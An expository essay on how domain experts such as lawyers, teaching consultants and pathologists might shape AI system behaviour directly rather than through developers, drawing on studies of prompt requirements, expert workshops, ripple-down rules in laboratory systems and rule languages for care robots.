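# Whether domain experts can shape AI system behaviour without developers as intermediaries

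## What developers do between a requirement and a system's behaviour

Hospitals, law firms, charities and public offices now use chatbots and other systems that run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. The clinicians and lawyers who know the work best seldom build these systems. They are domain experts, people with professional knowledge of a field who need not know how the system works inside. When they want a system to behave differently, a developer usually makes the change. Developers build or configure AI systems by technical means, and they turn the expert's request into instructions, code, tests or training data. Several research groups have proposed ways for experts to make such changes themselves. Some would also include affected stakeholders (anyone whose interests the system affects, whether or not they use it). Whether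 this can work depends on what developers do when they make these changes.

Even a small requirement can leave developers a lot to do. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which lawyers and mental health professionals drafted rules for a chatbot. One group of legal experts wrote that the chatbot should "require the user to indicate their jurisdiction before providing full responses". The law on rent deposits, dismissal or divorce differs between countries and often between states, so an answer that is right in one place may mislead in another.

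The lawyers' sentence is a normative requirement, a statement of how the system ought to behave. Someone has to translate it into something that changes what the system does. This translation involves five jobs: eliciting, encoding, testing, releasing and maintaining the requirement.

### Eliciting

Eliciting a requirement means finding out what people want in enough detail for someone else to build it. The lawyers' sentence doesn't define a "full response". A user who asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit could get an explanation of what deposits are for, a list of the points a court would consider, or a deadline and the name of a form. The deadline clearly depends on the location, but a cautious lawyer might hold back the list as well.

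The sentence also leaves open what happens if the user refuses. Another group in the same workshops wanted a stricter rule, under which the chatbot should not help at all if it cannot obtain essential details such as the date of the offence, the location and the user's current legal status. A user may have good reason not to say where she lives, such as a violent former partner. She can still get general information under the milder rule, but none under the stricter one.

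So the developer has to decide whom to ask. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) lists the people whose values might count: direct users, those who decide to deploy the system, people affected by its decisions, the majority of society, vulnerable groups and policymakers. The list does not include lawyers as such. Lawyers know what goes wrong when people rely on the wrong law, but that knowledge does not give them the right to speak for the woman who keeps her address private.

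Gaps of this kind can be dangerous. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) works through the rules for a care robot that assists a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. To respect the user's autonomy, one rule required the robot to call emergency support if it found the user on the floor, unless the user did not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbade the call when it mattered most. The corrected rule forbids the call only when the user is responsive and does not assent, so the robot must now also be able to detect whether the user is responsive. Similarly, a chatbot user who gives no jurisdiction because she does not know the word has not refused to give one.

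In design ethics, *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2013), proposed a three-level "values hierarchy" for reasoning from a general concern to a requirement. Values, such as privacy or autonomy, are at the top and describe what is morally desirable in the most general terms. Norms specify what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements specify what the product must do to comply with the norms. For the legal chatbot, the value might be protection from harm, the norm that nobody should be given another jurisdiction's law as if it applied to them, and the design requirement that the chatbot ask for the jurisdiction first.

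IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, describes the link between these levels as translation and explicitly says it is not deduction. Van de Poel's *Design for values* (2024) shows how much room this leaves, using a health app that designers could build in different ways while each truthfully saying they had implemented privacy. A designer who understands privacy as secrecy will collect as little data as possible and delete it after a time. One who understands it as control will build screens where users choose what to share and with whom, and a database that records their choices. One who understands it as information flowing only where the setting makes it appropriate, such as to one's doctor but not one's employer, must establish the norms for each setting before building anything.

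Developers can also work up the hierarchy by asking why a requirement exists. For the jurisdiction rule, the answer determines what the chatbot should do when a user refuses to give her jurisdiction. If the lawyers care about accuracy, the chatbot may tell her whatever is true in every jurisdiction. If they want to stop people from acting on legal information without a lawyer, general information is also a risk, and the stricter rule fits better. A developer who never asks will still build one of these versions, without knowing which one fits the lawyers' purpose.

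### Encoding

Encoding puts the requirement into a form that affects the system. A language model calculates each next piece of text from all the text before it, using billions of stored numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Developers can therefore change the input text, change the weights, or put a separate check around the model.

The simplest route is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The lawyers' rule might read: "If the answer depends on local law, ask which country and state apply. Until the user says, explain general principles only and give no deadlines." Editing the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the new wording can take effect with the next conversation. Feng and colleagues gave their model the experts' rules this way.

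Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer collects example conversations in which the assistant asks for the jurisdiction at the right moment, and trains the model on them until such replies become more likely. The behaviour then no longer depends on an instruction, but nobody can find the rule in the weights and edit its wording.

A filter is a separate program that checks the user's message or the model's draft reply and lets it pass, blocks it or sends it back. Here it might hold any draft that mentions a legal deadline until the user has named a place. Calinescu and colleagues combine training with such runtime checks in their robot, and point out that developers can update the checks without fully retraining the system.

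The maker of a model can use every route, but some other developers cannot. A firm that builds a legal chatbot on another company's model writes the system prompt and can add filters, but it can alter the weights only if that company publishes them or offers a service for altering them.

The system prompt looks like the easiest of these routes to hand over to experts, since their sentence is already in plain language, but research on coding assistants gives some reason for caution. *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions* (2026) describes programmers' prompts to these assistants as often ad hoc, and notes that many developers struggle to translate requirements into prompts consistently. *The Prompt Triangle* (2026) distinguishes the parts of a prompt that describe required functions or qualities from those that already prescribe a solution. In the wording above, "ask which country and state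 apply" is close to what the lawyers wanted, while "Give no deadlines" is a developer's guess at what they meant by a full response. Both instructions are in the same paragraph, and nothing marks the second as a guess.

Developers also decide whether to write a requirement down at all, because models meet some requirements without being told to. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising on trips and describing products) and measured how well models met each one with and without an instruction. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances, the share was 22.9%. The jurisdiction rule is conditional, since it matters only when the answer depends on local law, so leaving it out would be risky.

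Adding requirements to a prompt can also make a model less likely to meet each one. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements together, the average fell to 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Some of the requirements conflicted, but the models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may well handle longer lists better. An outside expert would still face the problem that a new rule can make a model less likely to follow one somebody else wrote, and reading the two rules would not reveal this.

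### Testing

Developers test a change by running the system on scenarios, which are concrete examples of use. For the jurisdiction rule, these would include a user who names her state at once, one who mentions a city in passing, one who refuses to give a location, one whose dispute crosses a border, and one who only wants to know what a tort is. Developers would also rerun older scenarios to look for regressions, which are cases the system handled well before the change and handles badly after it. For example, a chatbot might start asking for the jurisdiction of people who want help with a spreadsheet.

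Someone or something must then judge the replies. A short script can check simple features of the text. Judging whether a reply is "full" takes a reader, and when there are thousands of replies, developers often use a second language model as the judge. Yang and colleagues checked a sample of such verdicts by hand and found 95.6% agreement with people. Their requirements included making text easy to skim, which takes less expertise to judge than a point of tenancy law.

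Tzeng and Dignum distinguish verification (checking whether the implementation meets clearly defined requirements) from validation (checking whether the outputs fit the values behind those requirements). A chatbot that asks for the jurisdiction, is told "Ohio" and then gives California law would pass verification against the lawyers' sentence, which requires only that the user state a jurisdiction first. It would fail validation, but a developer without legal training would probably not notice the error.

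### Releasing

Test results usually come as rates. If the chatbot asks for the jurisdiction in 96 of 100 scenarios, someone has to decide whether the four failures are acceptable, and that depends on which scenarios they occurred in. The developer also decides whether to release the new version to all users at once and how to restore the old one if the new one causes problems.

Under Calinescu and colleagues' process, a system does not go into use if any stage fails and revision cannot fix the failure, and they count that cancellation as a good outcome. Their robot's engineers can describe its control logic in a formal model and check that model mathematically against each rule. No comparable proof is available for a language model, which may word its reply differently every time, so the decision to release it depends on a threshold that somebody chose.

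Organisations add their own conditions for a behaviour policy, which is a written set of rules and guidelines that a language model should follow. Feng and colleagues treat the policies from their workshops as early prototypes, and note that a finished policy often has polished wording, worked examples and legal sign-off.

### Maintaining

A rule that works at release can later stop working even if nobody edits it, because makers often replace their models and sometimes alter them without notice. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on the same prompts, performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of requirements that the prompt left unstated, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Only a developer who keeps a list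 of requirements, including those the prompt leaves unstated, and retests them after each update would catch such changes.

Legislatures also amend tenancy law, and rules that once differed by state may come to differ by city. Using a system can have unexpected effects too, which is why Van de Poel counts monitoring as part of design. His example is efficient products that people use more because they are cheaper to run, until the energy saving is gone. Users of the legal chatbot might learn to type any state's name to get past the question, and then receive a confident answer about the wrong law. Changing the wording would not fix this, so the developer would have to go back to the lawyers and elicit requirements again.

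### Four degrees of expert involvement

Passing work back and forth this way causes its own problems. Calinescu and colleagues observe that people without technical training often propose requirements that the technology cannot meet, and that engineers overlook nuances in the requirements it can meet. Experts can take on more or less of the work themselves. These arrangements are easiest to compare by what each would let the lawyers do.

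| Degree of involvement | What the lawyers do about the jurisdiction rule | What developers still do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Explain why the place matters and comment on proposals | All five jobs, including the choice of which advice to follow |
| Writing text that a developer implements | Draft the rule and perhaps define a "full response" | Encode, test, release and maintain it |
| Changing a running system within set limits | Edit the rule and put it into force | Build the means of editing, set the limits and maintain everything outside them |
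| Controlling the whole system | Choose the model, the instructions, the filters and the moment of release | Whatever the lawyers hire them to do |

Only the last two rows are direct adaptation, in which an expert or stakeholder changes a deployed system and puts the change into force without a developer translating it. The definition depends on who makes the change, and people can influence a system without changing it themselves. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts one of van de Poel's examples, the plan to dam the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet in the Dutch province of Zeeland. Fishermen, water sports enthusiasts and environmental organisations objected that the saltwater ecosystem would disappear, so engineers designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather. The objectors influenced the project a great deal, but the engineers made the design change.

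The lawyers in the workshops come under the second row. They rewrote a test model's instructions and saw its replies change, but the public did not use that model. If the same editor had controlled a live chatbot, their rule would have been direct adaptation, within the limits a developer had built into the editor. For example, if the editor had a field for questions the chatbot must ask first, a lawyer could add one about jurisdiction in a minute. She would still need a developer to make the chatbot withhold information until the user answers, if the editor had no field for that.

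## Why some researchers want experts and affected people to adapt systems directly

Some researchers argue that experts should adapt systems directly because their knowledge gets lost when developers turn what they say into a finished system. A more practical complaint is that developers take too long to make changes, or have moved on to other work by the time a problem appears. The political argument is that people affected by a system have a right to decide how it behaves, however good its developers are. Each argument needs different evidence, and most of the evidence so far is about how developers and experts work together.

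### A teaching chatbot and its experts

In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a team at a private American university for 12 weeks, from June to August 2025. One researcher joined the team, went to its daily meetings and observed its work for about 71 hours. Three developers were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching problems. The domain experts were mainly consultants at the university's teaching centre, who give lecturers this kind of advice in person.

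The developers wanted examples of good consultations to fine-tune a model and to use as a standard for judging its replies. They first hoped to record real consultations. But lecturers sometimes bring problems that could damage their careers, and the developers learned that recording might keep lecturers away or change what they said. The developers then staged a few conversations with four participants, but the transcripts were full of filler words and slow to clean. Finally, they built a simulator, a chatbot that played a lecturer with a problem, and paid 18 experts by the hour to answer it in writing.

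This gave them more than 130 dialogues, which they considered too few and too similar for fine-tuning. They therefore generated 1,000 artificial dialogues based on the experts' dialogues and trained the model on those. The team did not have time to check the artificial dialogues directly and looked only at the trained model's replies.

They also needed criteria for good replies, which a second language model could use to judge the chatbot. The developers drafted some from online advice about teaching consultations, but found them generic. Their project manager rated the draft criteria six out of ten and guessed that experts could raise them to about nine. The team then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts revised the draft, compared the chatbot's replies with the judge's scores, and then tried the chatbot themselves.

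The experts were supposed to assess the criteria the judge used to score the chatbot, but they found it hard to keep this separate from assessing the chatbot itself. One expert needed some time to work out which they were doing, and kept thinking about what they would want from the chatbot. This mistake is easy to make because a teaching consultant can recognise good advice but has probably never had to write marking instructions for a machine.

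It helped when the developers showed sample scores with the judge's explanations. But the experts could not change a criterion and see how the scores changed, so their revisions remained small, mostly clearer wording and adjusted scales. One expert asked for a way to edit the wording during the session and see how the judge then rated the same reply.

After the workshops, the experts were less involved in the evaluation because they found it tedious to read and rate whole conversations. The developers took over the rating, confident that they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. The developers then adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to those that experts and developers had given by hand. When nearly every reply got a perfect score on a criterion, they thought the criterion might not matter, because it did not distinguish their chatbot from a standard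 GPT model. That is reasonable for comparing two models, but the criterion may still be worth retesting after each update.

So the experts' knowledge reached the chatbot largely through artificial dialogues and the developers' idea of what the experts would say. Szymanski and colleagues did not measure how much of this knowledge was lost, which would have required a second chatbot that the experts had adjusted themselves. They also studied only one team and stopped before the chatbot went into use.

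Not all of the experts' complaints support direct adaptation either. One expert could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a sitting before the problems began to repeat, and felt uneasy about giving "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job. A tool for editing the criteria would have given the experts more control but taken more of their time.

### Reaching the right people

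The teaching consultants took part willingly, partly because colleagues at their own university ran the project. Several said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. Developers inside large firms often have a harder time. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, by Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, reports a four-year study of AI developers at a multinational fashion company it calls Weave. To build useful tools, these developers had to learn how stock allocators, store managers and finance managers did their work, but they had no authority to make any of them come to a meeting or explain anything.

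Narayanan and colleagues compare two projects by the same developers. In one, the developers drew out what the experts knew. In the other they failed to, and the tool also performed badly. Because the developers were the same, it is hard to blame the failure on poor interviewing skills alone.

Narayanan and colleagues attribute this to how the company had organised the work. The developers did better when it was clear whose job a task was, when the task was central to that job, and when everyone who did it worked in much the same way. The developers could then tell who the experts were, and the knowledge they needed was concentrated instead of scattered across the firm.

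The same would apply to the legal chatbot from the previous section. Suppose its developer needs to know when a landlord may keep a deposit. If one housing team at the firm handles deposits every day by a settled routine, she knows whom to ask, and one or two conversations may be enough. If litigators, paralegals and reception staff each handle deposits occasionally and in their own way, she may never find out whose answer to trust.

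The two projects differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each condition matters. The comparison gives a reason to doubt that training developers to ask better questions would be enough. But direct adaptation would have some of the same problems. When nobody can say whose task it is, it is also unclear who should get the editor. And if ten store managers each do a task differently, whoever writes the rule imposes her own way on the other nine, unless each of them can adjust a separate copy.

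Developers also tend to consult users late. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in industry try to make AI systems fair, safe and transparent. It finds that companies have involved users more often since 2023, for example in searching for failures, but mostly through user experience researchers and usually after the team has settled the core features. At that stage, a tenant can still complain that the legal chatbot words its question about jurisdiction badly, but it is too late for her to suggest that it put people in touch with a lawyer instead of answering them.

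Domain experts are expensive and have little time. Two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe teams that wanted experts to help evaluate a model but could not arrange this because the schedules did not match and the budget was too small. Every healthcare study in the review reported that privacy and compliance rules made it hard for developers to share internal data with clinicians. A clinician who adjusted a system inside her own hospital could at least work with cases she is already allowed to see.

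Most of this evidence is testimony from interviews, which were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies. Only two studies ran controlled experiments. Together, the studies describe well the obstacles to consulting outsiders, but they cannot show how the systems would have differed if outsiders had been involved earlier.

### Proposals for changing systems directly

The proposals differ in when people would make their changes. One, in *Canvil* (Feng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), is for the period before release, when designers are still drawing the screens. In the summer of 2023, the researchers interviewed 12 designers at a large technology company. The designers had clear ideas about how the language models in their products should behave, but engineers usually made the changes. One designer wanted to compare summaries of 50, 100 and 150 characters, but had to wait for engineers to test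 each length and send back the results. Another said such a round could take a couple of weeks.

Canvil is an add-on for Figma, a program for designing screens. Designers fill in five fields covering the model's role and tone, its audience, its instructions, its response to sensitive or off-topic requests, and examples of good replies. Canvil turns these into a system prompt. Designers can then send test messages or have the model write replies directly into a draft screen. A designer working on the legal chatbot could enter the jurisdiction rule under instructions and see within minutes whether the extra question confuses people or crowds a phone screen. When 17 designers tried Canvil in six groups, they used what they learned from revising the model's instructions to improve their screens, and vice versa.

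With Canvil, designers can change a prototype's instructions, and Feng and colleagues expect technical teams to refine the result before it goes into a product. Designers can therefore experiment without engineers, but engineers still control the release, so this is not yet direct adaptation. Designers are also intermediaries, because they research what users need and turn it into a design. A lawyer or a tenant would still have to go through them.

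In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) propose letting people change a system while they use it. They argue that people often recognise what they value only when a system gets it wrong, so developers cannot collect all the relevant values in advance. In their approach, which they call co-construction, users and the system work out the right behaviour together during use.

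In one study of what users would want to do, 12 people who use chatbots for research kept diaries of replies that did not fit. One participant asked broadly for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another asked for advice on studying people in distress, and the chatbot replied that excluding those in a mental health crisis would go against the aims of the research. In four workshops, the participants then proposed controls that might help, including a world map showing which places an answer draws on, a compass for shifting the focus elsewhere, sliders for weighing values against each other, and a daily limit on use. Several wanted to be able to refuse the model's help altogether, and saw this as a way of acting on their values.

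Under this proposal, any user could change how the system treats them in the middle of a conversation, leaving no time for a technical expert to review the change. Developers would decide beforehand which controls exist and what each one does to the model. A slider might add a line to the system prompt or choose among several draft replies.

The workshops produced sketches but no working software, and some sketches did not explain how a control would affect the model. Participants found it difficult to turn a value they cared about into a feature on a screen. One wrote in the diary that they knew no tricks for writing prompts and did not want to learn any. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could push work onto users, and say that taking part should be optional. They also insist that designers, developers and the organisations that deploy a system remain responsible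 for the harm it does.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) deals with systems that many people share, and its proposal depends on a distinction between intervention and reconfiguration. An intervention changes what a system does in a single case or for a limited time, after which the system returns to normal, while a reconfiguration lasts. On an office coffee machine, turning a knob to get one stronger cup is an intervention, because the next person still gets the usual strength. Changing the setting for every later cup is a reconfiguration.

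Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances, because it reacts to cars that pull in front of them, and then forget to switch it on again. With the intervention button's time limit, the assistant would come back on by itself and signal that it had done so.

Herrmann orders interventions by how much planning they require. The simplest is to reject or postpone a decision. People can also correct a decision, or change a rule or threshold for the current case. With more planning, they can suspend a rule for a whole type of case for some period and watch for side effects. If a court put a state's deposit rules on hold, a lawyer could stop the legal chatbot from answering questions about deposits in that state for a week.

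When people keep making the same intervention, the system probably needs a lasting change. Users might make small changes themselves and would propose larger ones to technical experts, who can carry them out and are responsible for them. Managers would decide who may intervene and under what conditions. Herrmann also considers it reasonable to bring in human expertise before any lasting change is complete, because the change affects everyone else who relies on the system.

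The lawyer's one-week stop would be direct adaptation with an expiry date, but a larger change that she could only propose would not. Nobody yet knows how well direct adaptation works. Herrmann knows of no complete interface for it, only single features such as the party button on a heating system, and worked out the levels of intervention by reasoning rather than experiment. Many of the examples also concern machines such as cars, pumps and warehouse systems. Raising a pump's alarm threshold has a fairly predictable effect, but a new instruction to a language model can weaken others, which makes it much harder to tell which changes are small enough for users to make alone.

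### Does translation lose too much knowledge?

Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, make a theoretical argument about the general lists of harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, that developers use to decide what to test. They borrow a contrast from anthropologists who study human rights. In translation, specialists carry a concept from one setting into another. In "vernacularization", a community adopts an outside principle and reworks it to fit its own life.

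Kennedy and Vargas Campos use schools as their example. Pupils accept more supervision than adults would elsewhere, and teachers may properly share sensitive information with parents, but pupils also need room to make mistakes without lasting consequences. A general privacy test might therefore flag a teacher reading a pupil's drafts and miss the harm in storing every early error for years. This is a good reason to distrust general lists. But Kennedy and Vargas Campos based their account of education on published scholarship, so it seems that specialists who read widely can notice much of what such lists leave out.

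It is also unclear that less of the experts' knowledge would be lost if they made the changes themselves. Much of it is tacit, meaning that they can do something well without being able to say how. A teaching consultant who cannot explain to a developer why a piece of advice is tactless will not find it easier to type the explanation into a form. She might do better if she could see a reply, change a phrase and look at the next reply, because she could then work from her reactions, but she could do this equally well with a developer beside her.

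The university study supports the same conclusion. The experts there asked for live testing and more time to think, and none was reported as objecting to developers' involvement itself. Szymanski and colleagues recommend better preparation for experts, interactive tools and regular expert reviews, all within a joint project. Narayanan and colleagues describe an earlier study, by van den Broek and others, in which developers and personnel staff built a hiring system together. The two groups learned from each other over repeated rounds and ended up with a way of working that neither had started with.

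Developers also have knowledge that can be lost if they are left out. They may remember that an earlier version of a rule caused trouble, and an expert working alone would need another way to find this out.

### Are developers too slow, or gone?

Waiting for developers to change a system does harm. A designer who waits two weeks for each result will try fewer versions, and a chatbot already in use keeps giving the wrong answer until somebody corrects it. A charity whose contractor has finished and left may have nobody to ask for changes.

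Although the complaint is common, the evidence for it is limited. The designers who talked to Feng and colleagues described work at one company in 2023, mostly on products still in development. The university study ended before the system was released. Neither study shows how long people wait for changes to a system already in use, where direct adaptation is supposed to help most.

Organisations could also deal with delay by paying for a faster service, such as a developer on call or an agreement that urgent corrections go live within a day. Whether this costs less than giving experts a tool to edit the system themselves depends on how often the system needs changing. A charity that rewords its chatbot twice a year probably does not need an editing tool that someone has to build, secure and maintain. A legal advice service covering fifty states might need corrections every week, and its lawyers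 could make many of them faster than they could explain them to a developer.

However, some of the waiting time goes into testing. If experts apply changes immediately, they will skip testing unless it becomes quick. Herrmann's time limits are useful because an emergency change that turns out badly would at least expire on its own.

### Do affected people have a right to decide?

The argument from rights would hold even if developers did everything well. Suppose the developers of the legal chatbot understand tenants perfectly and make every agreed change within the hour. The company still chooses which changes to agree to. Tenants might object to that, and more workshops would not resolve their objection, because the company could still overrule them.

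The people who build AI systems do not always want what the public wants. Deng and colleagues discuss a survey comparing AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans, which found that the public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy. Their review also covers work on healthcare projects in which medical experts worried that speed to market and profit were taking priority over patient care. Better communication may reveal such a conflict, but it does not settle whose priorities the system will follow. Leaving the decision to developers can therefore lead to a different result from leaving it to affected people, though this does not prove that affected people have a right to decide.

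Better collaboration could in principle answer the complaints about lost knowledge and delay, but answering this one would require giving someone other than the developer the authority to decide. Tenants could have that authority without editing prompts themselves. For example, a tenants' council could vote on whether the chatbot should help people who refuse to say where they live, and a contract could require the company to carry out the result.

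In that case translation is a problem again, because even if the council adopts the lawyers' rule, a developer still has to decide what counts as a full response, and could undo much of the council's decision that way. The council could protect itself by approving a set of sample replies along with the rule, or by making the wording changes itself and checking the results. The argument for hands-on control is strongest here, where people have a claim to decide and good reason not to leave the interpretation to somebody else.

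People may claim a say in how a system behaves because they have relevant expertise or because the system could harm them. Lawyers know the law, for example, but a tenant could lose her deposit if a chatbot gets a deadline wrong. The teaching consultants had both kinds of claim, since they knew the work and had reason to worry about their own jobs. The two kinds of claim can support different decisions, and people disagree about which should count for more.

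A change that affects only the person who makes it raises few of these difficulties. A researcher who moves her own slider towards non-American sources, for example, takes nothing away from anyone else. But someone who makes a lasting change to a shared system also decides for everyone else who depends on it, and they have a similar claim to take part in the decision.

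## Explicit rules that experts write and maintain

Some pathologists were making lasting changes to shared computer systems by themselves long before hospitals had chatbots. Those systems applied explicit if-then rules, which a person can read one at a time. More recently, robotics researchers have designed a rule language for lawyers, doctors and philosophers, with software that checks the rules for contradictions. In both cases, someone must first decide which facts and actions the rules can mention, which limits what the experts can control.

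### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Expert systems, which became popular in the 1980s, imitate a specialist by applying a large set of if-then rules. A developer called a knowledge engineer would interview the specialist, turn the answers into rules and ask what was missing. Computers could apply the rules in moments, but the interviews were slow, and the rules often failed on real cases. Builders of expert systems called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

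Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* (1998), put part of the blame on engineers for asking experts to state their knowledge in abstract form. They observe that experts are usually good at judging cases but not at this. Their method grew out of years spent maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system. The experts who helped with that work justified their judgements in ways that depended on the context, and never explained how they had reached them. For example, a doctor who diagnoses kidney disease might cite one test result to a colleague who thinks the patient is healthy, and a different one to a colleague who suspects dehydration. If an engineer writes down either answer as a general rule, the rule distinguishes kidney disease only from the alternative the doctor had in mind.

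### How ripple-down rules work

With ripple-down rules, the expert waits until the system gets a real case wrong, then enters the right conclusion and points out what distinguishes this case from an earlier one. The program turns her answer into a new rule and attaches it as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong conclusion.

Suppose a hospital laboratory's computer system has a single rule about potassium. If the level is high, the system prints "High potassium: review the patient urgently", because too much potassium can stop the heart. A pathologist wrote the rule for Mr Adams, whose kidneys were failing. The system stored his results as the rule's cornerstone case, the example that shows why the rule exists.

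Then Ms Baker's sample arrives. Her potassium is also high, so the system prints the urgent comment. But red blood cells in her sample have burst (haemolysis) and leaked potassium into it. The pathologist rejects the comment and enters "Potassium unreliable, sample haemolysed: please repeat the test". The system then lists how Ms Baker's case differs from Mr Adams's: her sample is haemolysed, her kidney function is normal rather than poor, and she is 34 rather than 71. The pathologist ticks haemolysis, and the system adds an exception to the first rule.

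A week later, Mr Cole's sample is also haemolysed and high in potassium. The system reports the result as unreliable and recommends a repeat. However, a clean sample from the day before was also high, so the pathologist suspects the danger is real. She enters a new comment requesting urgent review as well as a repeat. The list now compares Mr Cole's case with Ms Baker's, which produced the rule that has just failed. The pathologist ticks the previous day's result, which gives the laboratory its third rule after two corrections.

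| Rule | Condition | Comment | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Potassium is high | Review the patient urgently | Mr Adams |
| 2, an exception to rule 1 | The sample is haemolysed | Unreliable, repeat the test | Ms Baker |
| 3, an exception to rule 2 | Yesterday's potassium was also high | Review urgently and repeat | Mr Cole |

The system checks each new patient's results against rule 1, then works down through the exceptions for as long as the conditions hold, and uses the comment from the last rule satisfied. Mr Adams would still get the first comment because his sample was clean. Rule 3 can affect only patients with high potassium and a haemolysed sample, so the pathologist can add it without reading the laboratory's rules on anything else. By contrast, a line in a system prompt can affect any response, because the model processes the whole prompt every time.

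The comparison with cornerstone cases also works as a test. The new rule must exclude the stored case, because otherwise it would change a conclusion that an expert has already approved. But the test covers only stored cases. Suppose the laboratory had earlier sent the urgent comment for another haemolysed sample, and the pathologist had agreed with it. Since she corrected nothing, that patient never became a cornerstone case, and rule 2 would now give the same results a different comment without anyone noticing.

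The test doesn't distinguish a medical reason from a coincidence either. If the pathologist had ticked Ms Baker's age, the new rule would still have excluded Mr Adams, but the system would have called high potassium unreliable in other patients aged 34. Kang and colleagues examined how much the choice of difference matters by replacing the human expert with a program, using data from chess, noughts and crosses, and GARVAN-ES1. When the simulated expert had some knowledge of the subject, its rules made about as many errors on new cases as rules that a machine-learning program derived directly from the data. This was not true when the simulated expert ticked differences at random.

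The original method allowed only one conclusion per case, but a patient may have both a spoilt sample and a separate kidney problem. A later version lets several branches of rules each add a comment. A new rule near the top can then apply to many stored cases, and it must exclude all of them except those that should get the same comment. One condition may not be enough, since the new patient may differ from one stored case in age and from another in medication. The program therefore shows the expert one stored case at a time. Each time she ticks a condition, the program drops every case that the condition rules out, and it continues until no cases are left.

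### Thousands of rules in pathology

PEIRS, which added interpretations to chemical pathology reports, was the first system of this kind in routine clinical use. It went into use with about 200 rules. Kang and colleagues report that it later had about 1,800, all added by an expert without programming help. It needed a knowledge engineer only at the start, to model the data. PEIRS used the single-conclusion method, which *Paul Compton's home page* describes as a limitation.

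Pacific Knowledge Systems later sold ripple-down rules to laboratories in a product named Labwizard. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton and colleagues, 2006) reports that over 29 months of use in pathology, pathologists added over 16,000 rules while the system interpreted 6 million cases.

This is direct adaptation on a large scale. It also addresses the previous section's complaint about delay, at least for this kind of work, because a pathologist who spotted a mistake could correct it herself.

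These figures show heavy use, but they don't measure the quality of the comments. They come from researchers with a financial interest in the software, and the pathologists themselves judged whether the comments were right. A busy pathologist who skims the reports could let mistakes through. An independent test would need other pathologists to assess a sample of comments without knowing which ones came from the system.

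Laboratory data also suit the method unusually well, because every report has named numeric fields and a program can easily list how two patients differ. Somebody still has to set up those fields. In the invented laboratory, an engineer would have had to supply the haemolysis reading and link each patient to the previous day's result before the pathologist could tick either of them.

*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) draws on several years of the company's activity logs. The experts kept adding knowledge for years, just as quickly when the set of rules was large or old. The study leaves open whether experts in other fields would do the same, and there is reason to doubt it. Correcting a comment adds little work for a pathologist who already reviews reports as part of her job, but a lawyer doesn't normally read every reply a legal chatbot gives, so someone would first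 have to show her the bad ones.

Ripple-down rules can also correct a system that works in some other way. Compton describes them as a sort of wrapper. The underlying system's answer stands unless an expert has found a mistake and written a rule to override it. Compton and others used this method in 2009 to improve the detection of duplicate invoices, and in 2023 for credit risk, where a machine-learning model had too few examples of some kinds of case and got them wrong. Experts can thus correct a model's results without being able to read its weights. But the wrapper changes only the final answer, and the underlying model keeps making the same mistake wherever no rule catches it.

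### Rules for situations that have not happened yet

Waiting for a mistake is acceptable when a pathologist can correct a comment before it does any harm, but much less so for a robot that looks after someone at home. The care robot from the first section uses SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. People write these rules in advance, and software checks for situations in which they would fail.

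A SLEEC rule specifies what must happen when something occurs, and may include exceptions. In one much-used example, a robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, unless the user is undressed. In that case, it leaves them closed and explains why. If the user is also highly distressed, the robot opens them after all.

The word "unless" can make a rule ambiguous. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) criticises earlier work that treated it as a kind of "or", so that either the curtains open or the user is undressed. If there is a second exception, for when the user is distressed, this reading can produce two different rules. One is a single long "or": the curtains open, or the user is undressed, or the user is distressed. The other has a separate "or" for each exception. If the user is undressed but calm and the curtains stay closed, the robot has obeyed the first rule but broken the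 second, which requires that the curtains open or the user is distressed. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, avoid the problem by reading the exceptions from top to bottom and following the last one that applies.

The language distinguishes events from measures. Events happen at a moment, such as a smoke alarm sounding or the robot making a call. Measures are facts the robot can look up, such as whether the user agrees to a call. Rules can also set deadlines, which can make a conflict hard to see.

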